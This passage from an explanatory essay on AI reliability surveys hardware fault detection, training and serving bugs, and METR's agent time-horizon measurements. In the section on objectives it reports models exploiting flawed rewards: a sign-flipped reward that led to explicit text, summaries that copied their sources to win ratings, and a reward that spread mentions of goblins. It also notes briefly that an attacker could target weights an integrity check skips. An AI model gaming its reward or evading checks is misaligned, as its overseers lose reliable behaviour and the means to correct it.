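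Suppose the first matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the second has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The top right entry of their product is 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22. To protect the multiplication, the program gives the first matrix an extra row containing its column totals, (4, 6). It gives the second matrix an extra column containing its row totals, 11 and 15. Multiplying the enlarged matrices gives:

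| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Checksum | 62 | 72 | 134 |

The chip computes the checksums by multiplying, not by adding up the answers. The first, for example, is 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41. If nothing has gone wrong, each checksum still equals the total of its row or column.

Suppose a bit flip changes the 22 (10110 in binary) to 30 (11110). Row 1 adds up to 49 instead of 41, and column 2 to 80 instead of 72. The wrong entry must be where that row and column cross. Both totals are 8 too high, so the program subtracts 8 and gets 22 again.

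For matrices this small, the checksums more than double the work, because the chip calculates nine entries instead of four. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, they add only about 0.2%. The method can always find and repair a single wrong entry, but it may fail when several are wrong. If two entries in different rows and columns are both 8 too high, two rows and two columns fail the check. These cross at four entries, and the totals don't show which two are wrong.

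More seriously, the check cannot detect errors in its inputs. If the 4 in the first matrix had already changed to 5 in memory, the program would calculate the checksums from the 5, and all the totals would agree.

Chips usually respond to a failed check by repeating the multiplication. In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argued that repeating it after every error wastes energy, because language models tolerate many errors. Their design adds a small circuit that compares the column checksums, ignores small discrepancies and triggers a repeat only if there are too many large ones. The limit depends on the part of the network, and parts whose output goes straight to a rescaling step tolerate hardly any large errors.

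ReaLM was tested in simulations of a chip running at 0.72 volts instead of its usual 0.9, which saves energy but causes arithmetic errors. Without protection, errors in one component of OPT-1.3B raised the model's perplexity by 18.54. With ReaLM, the rise was 0.29, just under the limit of 0.3 that the circuit was set to accept. The circuit added 1.42% to the chip's area and 1.79% to its power use, and the chip used 23% less energy on that component than with earlier methods. For the most sensitive components, the saving was only about 3%.

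Xie and colleagues do not report a detection rate, which would mean little for a system that deliberately ignores harmless errors. They leave memory faults to error-correcting codes and do not consider permanent faults. They also exclude the multiplications a chip performs when generating a single reply one token at a time, because specialised circuits usually handle those.

### Testing the whole model

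A corrupted weight gets past the checksums, but it may still change the model's output. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) uses such changes to detect the corruption. It runs a fixed test prompt through the intact model and stores some of the numbers the model calculates just before choosing the next token. After each later reply, and before the user sees it, the system runs the same prompt again. An intact model should produce exactly the same numbers, so any difference means something has changed.

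They tried this on ten models with 1 to 30 billion weights, flipping a single random bit 500,000 times in each. Longer test prompts detected more of the flips but took more time:

| Length of test prompt | Flips detected | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1–99.8% | 1.0–7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.8–99.9% | 3.5–28.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, LM-Fix detects more than 94% of single-bit flips, but with the recommended 200 tokens, the detection rate was lower than that for five of the ten models. Most of the undetected flips were in the lowest bits of a number and had no meaningful effect on perplexity.

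When the test fails, LM-Fix clears the chip's cache, a small store of recently used data, and tries again. If the fault is still there, it compares each layer's output with a stored copy to find the damaged layer, then locates the bad weights by row and column, much as the checksums do. It restores the weights by solving equations. For example, suppose a unit had the weights 5, 2 and 4, and LM-Fix stored its output of 19 for the inputs 1, 3 and 2. If the middle weight *w* is now corrupt, solving 5 + 3*w* + 8 = 19 gives its original value, 2.

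The stored results take up 1.9% to 5% as much memory as the model and can restore up to 50 weights in each layer exactly. Tahmasivand and colleagues report that restoring weights this way is more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model.

They also say that LM-Fix handles faults in arithmetic, but that can be true only of faults that persist. If the chip makes a single mistake while the model is generating a reply and then works normally, the test that follows will pass and the user will get the bad reply. Another problem, which Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) raise in *BitFlipScope*, is that one fixed prompt may not use every part of the network. An attacker who knew the prompt could look for weights that it doesn't test.

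BitFlipScope, developed by Karamat and colleagues, focuses on finding the damaged weights. If a clean copy of the model is available, it gives both copies the same text and looks for the place where their internal numbers start to diverge. It then compares the weights only in that part of the network, which in one example takes about 1% as many comparisons as checking every weight. Replacing the damaged weights fully restored accuracy in every test.

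Each block of layers adds its result to a running total, which lets BitFlipScope look for a damaged block without a clean copy of the network. It multiplies one block's result by factors between 0.6 and 1.4 and measures the loss on questions with known answers. This barely changes the loss if the block is healthy, but if the block is damaged, the loss rises sharply for factors above 1 and falls for factors below 1. BitFlipScope then switches off the damaged block by setting its factor to zero.

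| Model | Intact | After one harmful bit flip | With the damaged block off |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 61.0% | 3.2% | 51.0% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 69.0% | 3.9% | 56.0% |

These are scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A loss of 10 or 13 points is still substantial, so this kind of adaptation is better suited to a device that can't download a clean copy than to a data centre that can.

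The method found the right block in all eight single-flip tests, four in each model. But Karamat and colleagues chose very damaging flips, which are the easiest to find. The method might miss a fault with less obvious effects, like those that left Rubey and colleagues' agents writing fluently while taking the wrong action.

### Preserving the network's own mistakes

These methods can be combined, since memory codes protect stored numbers, checksums protect multiplications, and a test prompt can reveal lasting damage that both miss. They would not prevent the crashes that Chai and colleagues found, which came from illegal memory addresses, but operators notice a crash and can restart the program.

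Nearly all of these methods aim to make the computer perform the trained network's calculation correctly. If the network itself is wrong, they preserve the mistake. Suppose a model has learned a drug dose that is ten times too high. The memory code keeps the weights that produce that dose intact, and the checksums confirm that the chip has multiplied them correctly. LM-Fix's test also passes, because its reference results came from the same model. If a developer corrected the weights but forgot to update those results, LM-Fix would treat the correction as damage and restore the incorrect dose.

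Training with faults is a partial exception, because it changes what the network learns. It slightly raised the normal accuracy of most of Zahid and colleagues' networks. But the training examples and objective stay the same, so this method won't correct a wrong dose in the training text or a badly chosen objective.

| Mechanism | Faults covered | Faults missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and fault-aware training | Dead or stuck units and lost connections like those in training | Faults of other kinds, or at higher rates than in training | No extra time for small image networks, more training text for language models |
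| Clipping | Numbers far outside their normal range | Wrong numbers within the range | Extra comparisons, and some accuracy if the limits are tight |
| Standard memory correction | One wrong bit in a block (two are detected but not repaired) | Larger errors, and all errors in calculation | 6.25% extra memory |
| RangeGuard | Up to two badly wrong numbers in a block | Small changes, three or more bad numbers, and errors in calculation | A new memory controller and inexact repairs |
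| Checksums, as in ReaLM | Errors in matrix multiplication | Inputs that were already wrong | 1.42% more chip area and 1.79% more power, plus repeated work |
| LM-Fix | Lasting changes to weights | Brief miscalculations, and 0.2–8.9% of single flips | 1.0–7.7% more time and 1.9–5% more memory |
| BitFlipScope | Severe damage to a block of layers | Possibly quieter faults, which are untested | Many trial runs, and 10–13 points of accuracy without a clean copy |

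## Whether bugs in code and training stop AI systems from working

Building and running a large language model takes thousands of chips, a great deal of hand-written code and an objective that somebody has to define. Developers have published accounts of faults in all three, often in systems that worked anyway. If defects kept software from being intelligent, these developers should have run into the problem by now.

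### A training run that stopped eight times a day

Meta used up to 16,000 GPUs to train the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights. The GPUs work in step, so a single failure may force the whole job to restart. Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), counts 466 interruptions in 54 days of training. Maintenance and deliberate changes by operators caused 47. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these, faults in the GPUs' main memory caused 72, and software bugs caused 54.

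Individually, the parts were reasonably reliable. If all 16,000 GPUs ran for the full 54 days, that is about 21 million GPU-hours, with one unexpected interruption for every 50,000 GPU-hours, or more than five years of work by a single GPU. But Dijkstra's arithmetic applies to the whole cluster. With almost eight independent interruptions a day on average, the chance of a day without any is about 1 in 2,300.

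Meta's training run succeeded because it could resume after failures. A training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and whatever else it needs to resume. After a failure, it goes back to the last checkpoint and loses only the work done since then. Suppose it saves a checkpoint every 20 minutes and takes five minutes to restart. Each failure then wastes 15 minutes on average, so eight failures a day waste two hours, or about 8% of the day. Meta reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the time, and that automation handled all the failures except three that needed significant intervention by engineers.

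This is the kind of recovery that Gray recommended, and it works for some software bugs as well as for broken chips. But all 54 bugs in Meta's list stopped the job, so people knew about them. The list leaves out any bug that let training continue with wrong numbers. Meta's engineers found some problems like that when they trained with the work divided among the GPUs in different ways and noticed that the losses didn't match. They fixed several numerical faults as a result.

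### Chips that miscalculate without stopping

A GPU that stops is easier to deal with than one that keeps running but makes calculation errors. During training, the GPUs process different examples and then combine the corrections they calculate, so one wrong number can quickly affect the whole cluster. Majority voting can't remove the error, because normally no other GPU has done the same calculation.

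*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, looks for such errors while a model is training. Repeating every calculation would double the amount of computation, so their system, Aegis, uses checks that require less. It adds checksums to a sample of the matrix multiplications and repeats a calculation only if its checksum looks suspicious. Training programs already discard some intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later, so Aegis also compares the two versions. It does the slow repeats when the GPUs would otherwise be idle. Aegis slowed training by 0.86%.

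Over 35 million GPU-hours, Aegis found 18 cases of silent data corruption on 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have about one case every eight days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as a loss value of NaN (not a number).

All 18 came from lasting defects in particular GPUs, but the defects didn't show up every time. The researchers trained a small model 50 times with identical settings on one faulty GPU, and only one run differed from the rest. They then repeated a single matrix multiplication 920,000 times. One number in the result should have been about −8.6 × 10²⁰, but very rarely the GPU returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. Another GPU passed every test after a reboot, but the same memory fault returned a month later.

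This makes faulty chips hard to screen out in advance. The manufacturer's tests, which take hours, found only two of eight machines that had already corrupted data. Those eight were hard cases, since they had passed strict tests before joining the cluster. Aegis found all eight, but it needed several kinds of check. During the deployment it missed at least one other faulty GPU, whose errors arose in a part of the model it doesn't monitor, and Lei and colleagues can't rule out that it missed more.

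Corruption is also easy to mistake for something else. In one incident on about 10,000 GPUs, the loss jumped sharply. But according to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), many such jumps come from the design of the model, the data or the training settings, and researchers have paid less attention to hardware as a cause. Normal variation in the loss can hide smaller effects. The counts show that corruption happens regularly in large training runs, but they don't measure how much worse it makes the finished models.

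### How learning can hide a bug

Training can adjust a neural network's weights to compensate for a bug in its code, whereas a wrong rule in a hand-written program stays wrong until someone corrects it.

In the network with one weight, training moved the weight, *w*, to 3, so that the network answered 6 to the input 2. If a bug halved every input before it reached the network, the network would receive 1 instead of 2, and training would move *w* to 6, because 6 × 1 = 6. The network's answers would still be correct, so no test of them would reveal the bug. Fixing the bug later without retraining the network would break the working system, because it would then answer 6 × 2 = 12.

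Sometimes a network can only partly compensate for a bug. Suppose a network estimates house prices from floor area and number of rooms, and a bug replaces the number of rooms with zero. Training will give more weight to floor area, since large houses tend to have more rooms. The estimates will be a little worse, but the program won't crash, and a developer who has never seen the correct version will have no better estimates to compare them with.

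A mistake in some of the most widely used training software went largely unnoticed in this way. Training programs usually process a batch of texts each time they change the weights. If the batch doesn't fit in memory, the program can split it into groups, calculate the corrections for each group and combine them, a technique called gradient accumulation. The result should be the same as for the whole batch, but in October 2024 a user, Benjamin Marie, reported that it wasn't. *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), by the training software company Unsloth, notes that someone else had discovered the problem in 2021.

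The programs averaged the loss per token within each group and then averaged the groups, which is only right if the groups all have the same number of tokens. Suppose one group has 100 tokens with a total loss of 200, and another has 10 tokens with a total loss of 40. The average loss over the whole batch is 240 ÷ 110, or about 2.2. The faulty method averages the two group averages, 2 and 4, and gets 3. Each token in the short group counts ten times as much as a token in the long one, so short texts influence training too much.

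Some people had blamed rounding, but more precise arithmetic made no difference. The discrepancy disappeared when Unsloth's developers left out the division by the number of tokens, which showed that this step was the cause. They also gave a proof that the faulty method always produces a higher loss, but it assumes that a text's total loss doesn't depend on its length. If the 10 tokens in the short group had a total loss of 10 instead of 40, the faulty method would give 1.5, while the correct average is 1.9. Developers therefore couldn't rely on an unusually high loss to alert them to the bug.

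Unsloth showed that the bug changed the trained weights, but did not report testing whether the models gave worse answers. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) says the bug had been in the company's Transformers library "for some time". The company wrote a fix in less than 24 hours, about three years after someone first noticed the problem.

Another bug at Hugging Face was more serious and forced engineers to restart a whole training run. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) recounts that they had trained a model with three billion weights on a trillion tokens when they found that it was performing worse than expected. They had split the layers among several GPUs, and each GPU should have filled its part with different random starting weights. But all of them used the same seed, the number from which a computer generates its random numbers. When two units start with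 the same incoming and outgoing weights, training gives them the same corrections, so they can remain copies of each other and waste part of the network.

### Crashes and silent bugs

In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) classified faults in neural-network software, drawing on 1,059 bug reports, code changes and forum posts, and on interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners. They then surveyed 21 other developers, and 13 of the 15 kinds of fault had each been encountered by at least half of them. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) identified 77 reproducible bugs that give no warning among 1,168 reports about Google's TensorFlow.

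The newer software that runs language models has similar bugs. In *The Foundation Cracks*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 313 bug fixes made in 2024 in Transformers and in vLLM, a popular program for running trained models. Of these bugs, 169 (54%) caused crashes, while 120 (38%) let the program finish with a wrong result. Most of the others wasted time or memory.

The two libraries together had 7,748 working tests, but these missed most of the bugs. In 42% of the missed cases, the tests didn't include an input that would trigger the bug. In 32%, no test ran the relevant code, and in 26%, a test ran it but didn't check the result well enough. Tests for silent bugs are especially hard to write. Every crash is a failure, but whether a number is wrong depends on what the program was supposed to calculate, so *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) argues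 that no universal test can catch all silent bugs. Jiang and colleagues could only count bugs that somebody had found and fixed, so the true share of silent ones is probably higher than 38%.

Even software from Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, contains silent bugs. *TTrace* (2025) describes a tool that detected all 11 known silent bugs in older versions of two Nvidia training libraries. It then found three new ones in the latest stable releases, which Nvidia confirmed.

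A bug can make a model much less accurate without producing any warning. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, collected 90 such silent errors from vLLM and a similar program, SGLang. One of them lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on HellaSwag by nearly 30%. The developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found a mistake in how the program limited the amount of earlier text that parts of the model use.

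With this bug, the model could still set out a calculation in good English. Asked for the total of an order of sandwiches, crisps and biscuits with a delivery fee and a tip, it correctly worked out $15, $3 and $2 for the food, then added 15 + 15 + 15 and answered $100. The same model on a correct program answered $29. Training could not compensate for the bug, which was in the program that ran the finished model. The bug was hidden because the model kept writing fluently with part of its calculation disturbed, much as Rubey and colleagues' agents did with corrupted weights.

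### Three bugs behind Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why the company's Claude models gave worse answers at times during August and early September of that year. All the causes were in the software that runs the models.

From 5 August, a routing bug sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of the model's requests went to the wrong servers. The bug affected some users much more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, a programming tool, during this period had at least one message misdirected.

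On 25 August engineers also introduced a configuration mistake that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. A few people who asked questions in English found a Thai or Chinese word in the middle of the answer, and others got programs with obvious syntax errors.

The remaining bug had been hidden since at least December 2024. Claude picks each token at random from among the most probable ones. Several chips share the calculation, so the program has to compare probabilities across them. That December, engineers noticed that the program occasionally dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the underlying cause, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been masking a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions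 for the chip. This bug sometimes made a fast method for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results.

This bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of bug an elusive design fault. It also shows that a fix for one problem can hide an unrelated fault, and that removing the fix can expose it.

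Users complained in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until near the end of the month. The company's usual tests had missed the problem, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The bugs caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed inconsistent, and many users noticed nothing wrong.

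Small bugs are also hard to detect because test scores vary by chance. Suppose a bug lowers a model's score from 80% to 79.6%. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, enough to hide a drop of 0.4. The test would need 40,000 questions to reduce this variation to 0.2 points, half the size of the drop. A test run on a separate, correctly configured server won't reveal a routing bug, however many questions it has. Anthropic now plans to test its live systems continuously.

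Claude remained useful to many people during this episode despite three serious bugs in its software, which is evidence against the claim that bugs prevent competence. But the same robustness kept its makers from noticing the bugs.

### Good performance on the wrong objective

A fault in the objective can leave a system's abilities intact and turn them to the wrong purpose. The clearest example comes from an experiment at OpenAI, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). People rated samples of a language model's writing, and a second network learned to predict their ratings. Training then adjusted the language model to earn a higher predicted rating, or reward. To keep the writing natural, the researchers subtracted a penalty that grew as the model departed from its original style:

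objective = reward − penalty

One change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The combined effect was to seek the lowest ratings while still favouring natural language:

objective = −reward − penalty

Some invented scores show what follows from this:

| Text | Reward | Penalty | Intended objective | Objective with the bug |
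|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly sentence | 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| A fluent, obscene sentence | −3 | 1 | −4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | −3 | 20 | −23 | −17 |

The researchers had told the raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model quickly learned to write only such text, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. The raters could have seen what was happening, but they had no way to stop it. The researchers later suggested borrowing Toyota's idea of a cord that any worker can pull to halt the production line.

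This model's grammar and fluency are undamaged, and training raised the metric it was meant to raise.

In another part of the project, the objective went wrong without any bug. A model trained to summarise texts learned to copy from them. The version with the most training from human ratings took whole sentences from its source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for the posts and 84% for the news. The researchers had asked raters to mark down inaccuracy and repetition, but not copying. They suspected that raters who worked quickly judged summaries mainly by whether they were copied, because that is easy to check. Copying did keep most of the summaries accurate.

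In 2026, OpenAI found a comparable flaw in much more capable models. ChatGPT often mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to "Nerdy", a personality users could choose. A reward signal used in training it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the others.

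The remaining third of the mentions came from outside that personality, because later rounds of training had spread the habit. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March, removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality.

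Mentions of goblins are harmless, and people notice them because goblins seldom come up in conversation. If a reward slightly favoured flattery or overconfidence about medicine, that behaviour might spread in the same way but be harder to notice.

Redundancy can't correct a wrong objective if all the copies share it, and it may make matters worse. Suppose a flawed reward favours one answer, and three copies of a model each independently give that answer 90% of the time. By von Neumann's formula, their majority gives it 97.2% of the time, because the vote overrides most of the better answers that individual copies happen to give. Going back to a checkpoint doesn't help either, because further training with the same reward produces the same behaviour. The correction has to come from a standard other than the reward, such as the judgment of a rater who can stop the run.

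### AI that looks for bugs in AI

Language models can now do part of the self-repair that Wood expected. Gu and colleagues built Ekka, a system in which AI agents search for the cause of a silent error in a program such as vLLM. Ekka needs a second program, usually slower and simpler, that runs the same model correctly. The agents work out which parts of the two programs correspond, even if they are named or arranged differently, and write code to line up the results.

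Small differences between the programs are normal because both round their numbers. To tell rounding from a bug, Ekka also runs the correct program at high precision and uses that result as a standard. For each part of the model, it calculates

error ratio = (suspect program's distance from the standard) ÷ (correct program's distance from the standard)

The ratio is the suspect value's error divided by the correct program's ordinary rounding error. If the precise value is 10 and the correct program gives 10.01, a suspect value of 10.02 has a ratio of 2, while a value of 13 has a ratio of 300. Ekka looks for the earliest part where the ratio rises and stays high.

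On a set of real bugs, Ekka identified the cause on the first attempt in 80% of cases and within five attempts in 88%, at an average cost of about $30 per bug. It also found the causes of four new errors, which the programs' developers confirmed. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that OpenAI similarly used its coding agent, Codex, to find the faulty reward signal by comparing training outputs that mentioned goblins with outputs that didn't.

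In both cases, though, the search began with something that already looked wrong. OpenAI knew which words to look for, and Ekka starts from a known discrepancy and a trusted program to compare against. That program may itself be faulty, which is a mild form of Bach's regress. Gu and colleagues recommend Hugging Face's Transformers, for example, whose developers made 230 of the 313 fixes in the 2024 study. Ekka can't find a bug that both programs share, and it can't be used on a new model that has no second program. It also covers only bugs in the model's own code and the routines that do its arithmetic, which account for about half of the silent errors in the study, and it finds the causes of bugs but doesn't fix them.

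In an experiment by Ron and colleagues, many of the programs that AI agents wrote never failed, but others did, so AI programmers add bugs as well as remove them. Different agents also made some of the same mistakes, so an AI reviewer may overlook an AI author's mistakes. The programs were small and had a precise specification, so the results don't establish how well AI can maintain the huge, changing code it runs on.

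Wood's idea of a huge improvement in a single afternoon looks doubtful for a different reason. Most of a trained network's competence is in its weights, and correcting the source code doesn't correct them. Even if an agent had found Hugging Face's seed bug in minutes, the engineers would still have had to repeat a trillion tokens of training. Fixing the program that runs a finished model takes effect at once, but it only restores the performance the weights already allowed. Repairs can make an AI more intelligent, and so better at finding the next bug, mainly through the next training run, which takes weeks or months for the largest models.

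### The projects that nobody reports

Claude in August 2025 was competent despite its bugs, as were models that people ran on Transformers and vLLM in 2024. These examples refute the sceptics' strongest claim, that defects prevent AI from being capable.

It is much harder to say how often bugs ruin an attempt to build an AI system, because the evidence comes from systems that somebody finished. A company that abandons a model because nobody can find out what is wrong with it has little reason to publish what happened. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) says that research reports "only show what worked" and leave out the loss spikes and late-night debugging. The published successes could look much the same whether bugs ruined one project in ten or nine in ten. The record is therefore compatible with Bach's milder expectation that reliability problems would slow AI down.

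Silent bugs also distort the published results of models that work. If Hugging Face's engineers had lacked a clear idea of how well their model should be doing, they might have finished training it with the seed bug in place. They would then have published a working model with respectable scores, and readers would have taken those scores as the best that a model of that size and design could do.

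## Whether checking and retrying can keep long tasks on course

Meta's engineers could restart their training run from a checkpoint because most of the failures stopped the job. An agent that misreads a file early in a long task usually carries on, and all its later work depends on the misreading. So an agent can be good at every kind of step and still rarely succeed at a long task. If agents never repaired their mistakes, their chance of completing a task correctly would be the product of the success rates of its steps, as in Dijkstra's arithmetic. Researchers can measure how close agents come to this by testing them on tasks of different lengths.

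### A half-life for agents

Most of the evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues gave agents tasks in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning, and timed skilled people on the same kinds of work. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. The horizon measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long it can run, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

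Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a very simple explanation of the results. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, its success rate decays like a radioactive element:

success rate = ½^(*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. An agent with a horizon of one hour completes 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. It succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks of up to ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.322 hours, or about 19 minutes, and at least 99% of the time on tasks of up to 52 seconds.

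The rule also explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both. Ord took the rule's good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which one failure makes the whole task fail, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The best model in the first METR data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The half-life rule predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is close enough given the noise. People did not fit the rule. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours, whereas a constant failure rate would predict 0.4% for the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives.) Ord thought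 people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, though he noted that pooling people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

Later models had much longer horizons, and the half-life rule fitted at least one of them badly. *Impact of Modelling Assumptions on Time Horizon Results*, a March note from METR (2026), puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes. By the half-life rule, its 80% horizon should be 3.9 hours, but METR's estimate was a little over one hour.

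METR fits a different curve, with a slope β that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

On this curve the 80% horizon is *h* ÷ 4^(1/β). With a slope of 0.6, it is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, roughly what METR found for Opus 4.6. The 12-hour figure is therefore a poor guide for someone who needs a job done four times in five.

The 12-hour figure is also only a rough estimate. When METR's analyst counted all of the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. The 50% horizon fell despite the better results because the curve was steeper without the failures on easy tasks. METR cautioned in a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations that the 50% and 80% horizons are not fully independent estimates, since both come from a single curve with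 two adjustable numbers. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours and 11 minutes. The choice of tasks matters most, and often makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. It gives no 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

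Outside analysts have found the growth rate of time horizons more robust than their exact length. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the normal difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

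### Whether agents get steadier as they go

Hamilton (2026), in the blog post *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, let the failure rate change during a task. He used a standard curve from survival analysis, the Weibull distribution, which one can write as

success rate = ½^((*t*/*h*)^κ)

With κ equal to 1, this is Ord's rule. A κ below 1 means that an agent which has got through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in each further minute. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. The difference is large even when the 50% horizon is the same. For a horizon of one hour, the formula gives:

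| κ | 80% horizon | Success on a four-hour task | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 19 minutes | 6% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 (many agents) | 9 minutes | 20% | 9% |
| 0.37 (people) | 3 minutes | 31% | 22% |

Ord accepted this and withdrew the constant rate in a February 2026 blog post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He pointed out that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's. Nobody knows which is right, so the horizon at the reliability that much useful work needs remains "deeply uncertain".

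Success rates on actual research work also fall more slowly with task length than the half-life rule predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under the half-life rule, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so 46% would have fallen to about 21%.

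A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the curve Hamilton found even if agents never repair their mistakes. He read it roughly as evidence that agents catch their mistakes and settle into a task. Suppose an agent gets through each hour of an easy task 90% of the time and each hour of a hard task 10% of the time. If half the tasks of every length are easy, it completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 41% of two-hour tasks and 36.5% of three-hour tasks. The failure rate is constant within every task, but the overall hourly rate seems to fall steeply as tasks get longer because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

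Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that no curve of the kinds that METR and Hamilton fit, however precisely measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeating the same tasks helps, because if the failure rate is constant within a task, succeeding at it four times in a row is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a task four times as long. The horizon for four straight successes should then be four times shorter than the ordinary one, and if the failure rate falls during a task, it should be shorter still. A preprint by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, found it only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter in METR's data.

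The repeated runs provide no evidence that agents become more reliable as a task goes on, and for some leading models they suggest the opposite. Zhao, who reports that AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, offers two possible explanations. Failure rates may rise within a task because mistakes accumulate. Or human working time may be only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an agent, so that it reliably solves some three-hour tasks and reliably fails others. In METR's newer data, the result also depends on how METR obtained the human times, and it disappears for the leading models when the analysis includes only tasks that people completed while being timed.

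### What another attempt is worth

If the second explanation is right, letting an agent try again is less likely to make it dependable. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This pattern is common across models. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, that would happen in about 60% of the sets.

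If the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate is 50%. If it can attempt each task up to five times, with a perfect test for success, the rate rises to about 66%. If it instead had a 50% chance of success on every task, five attempts would raise the rate to 97%. Retrying, like voting, doesn't help with tasks the agent always fails.

A real test also makes mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right, *a* the chance that the test accepts right work, and *b* the chance that it accepts wrong work. If the agent keeps trying until the test accepts something, the share of accepted work that is right is

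*pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

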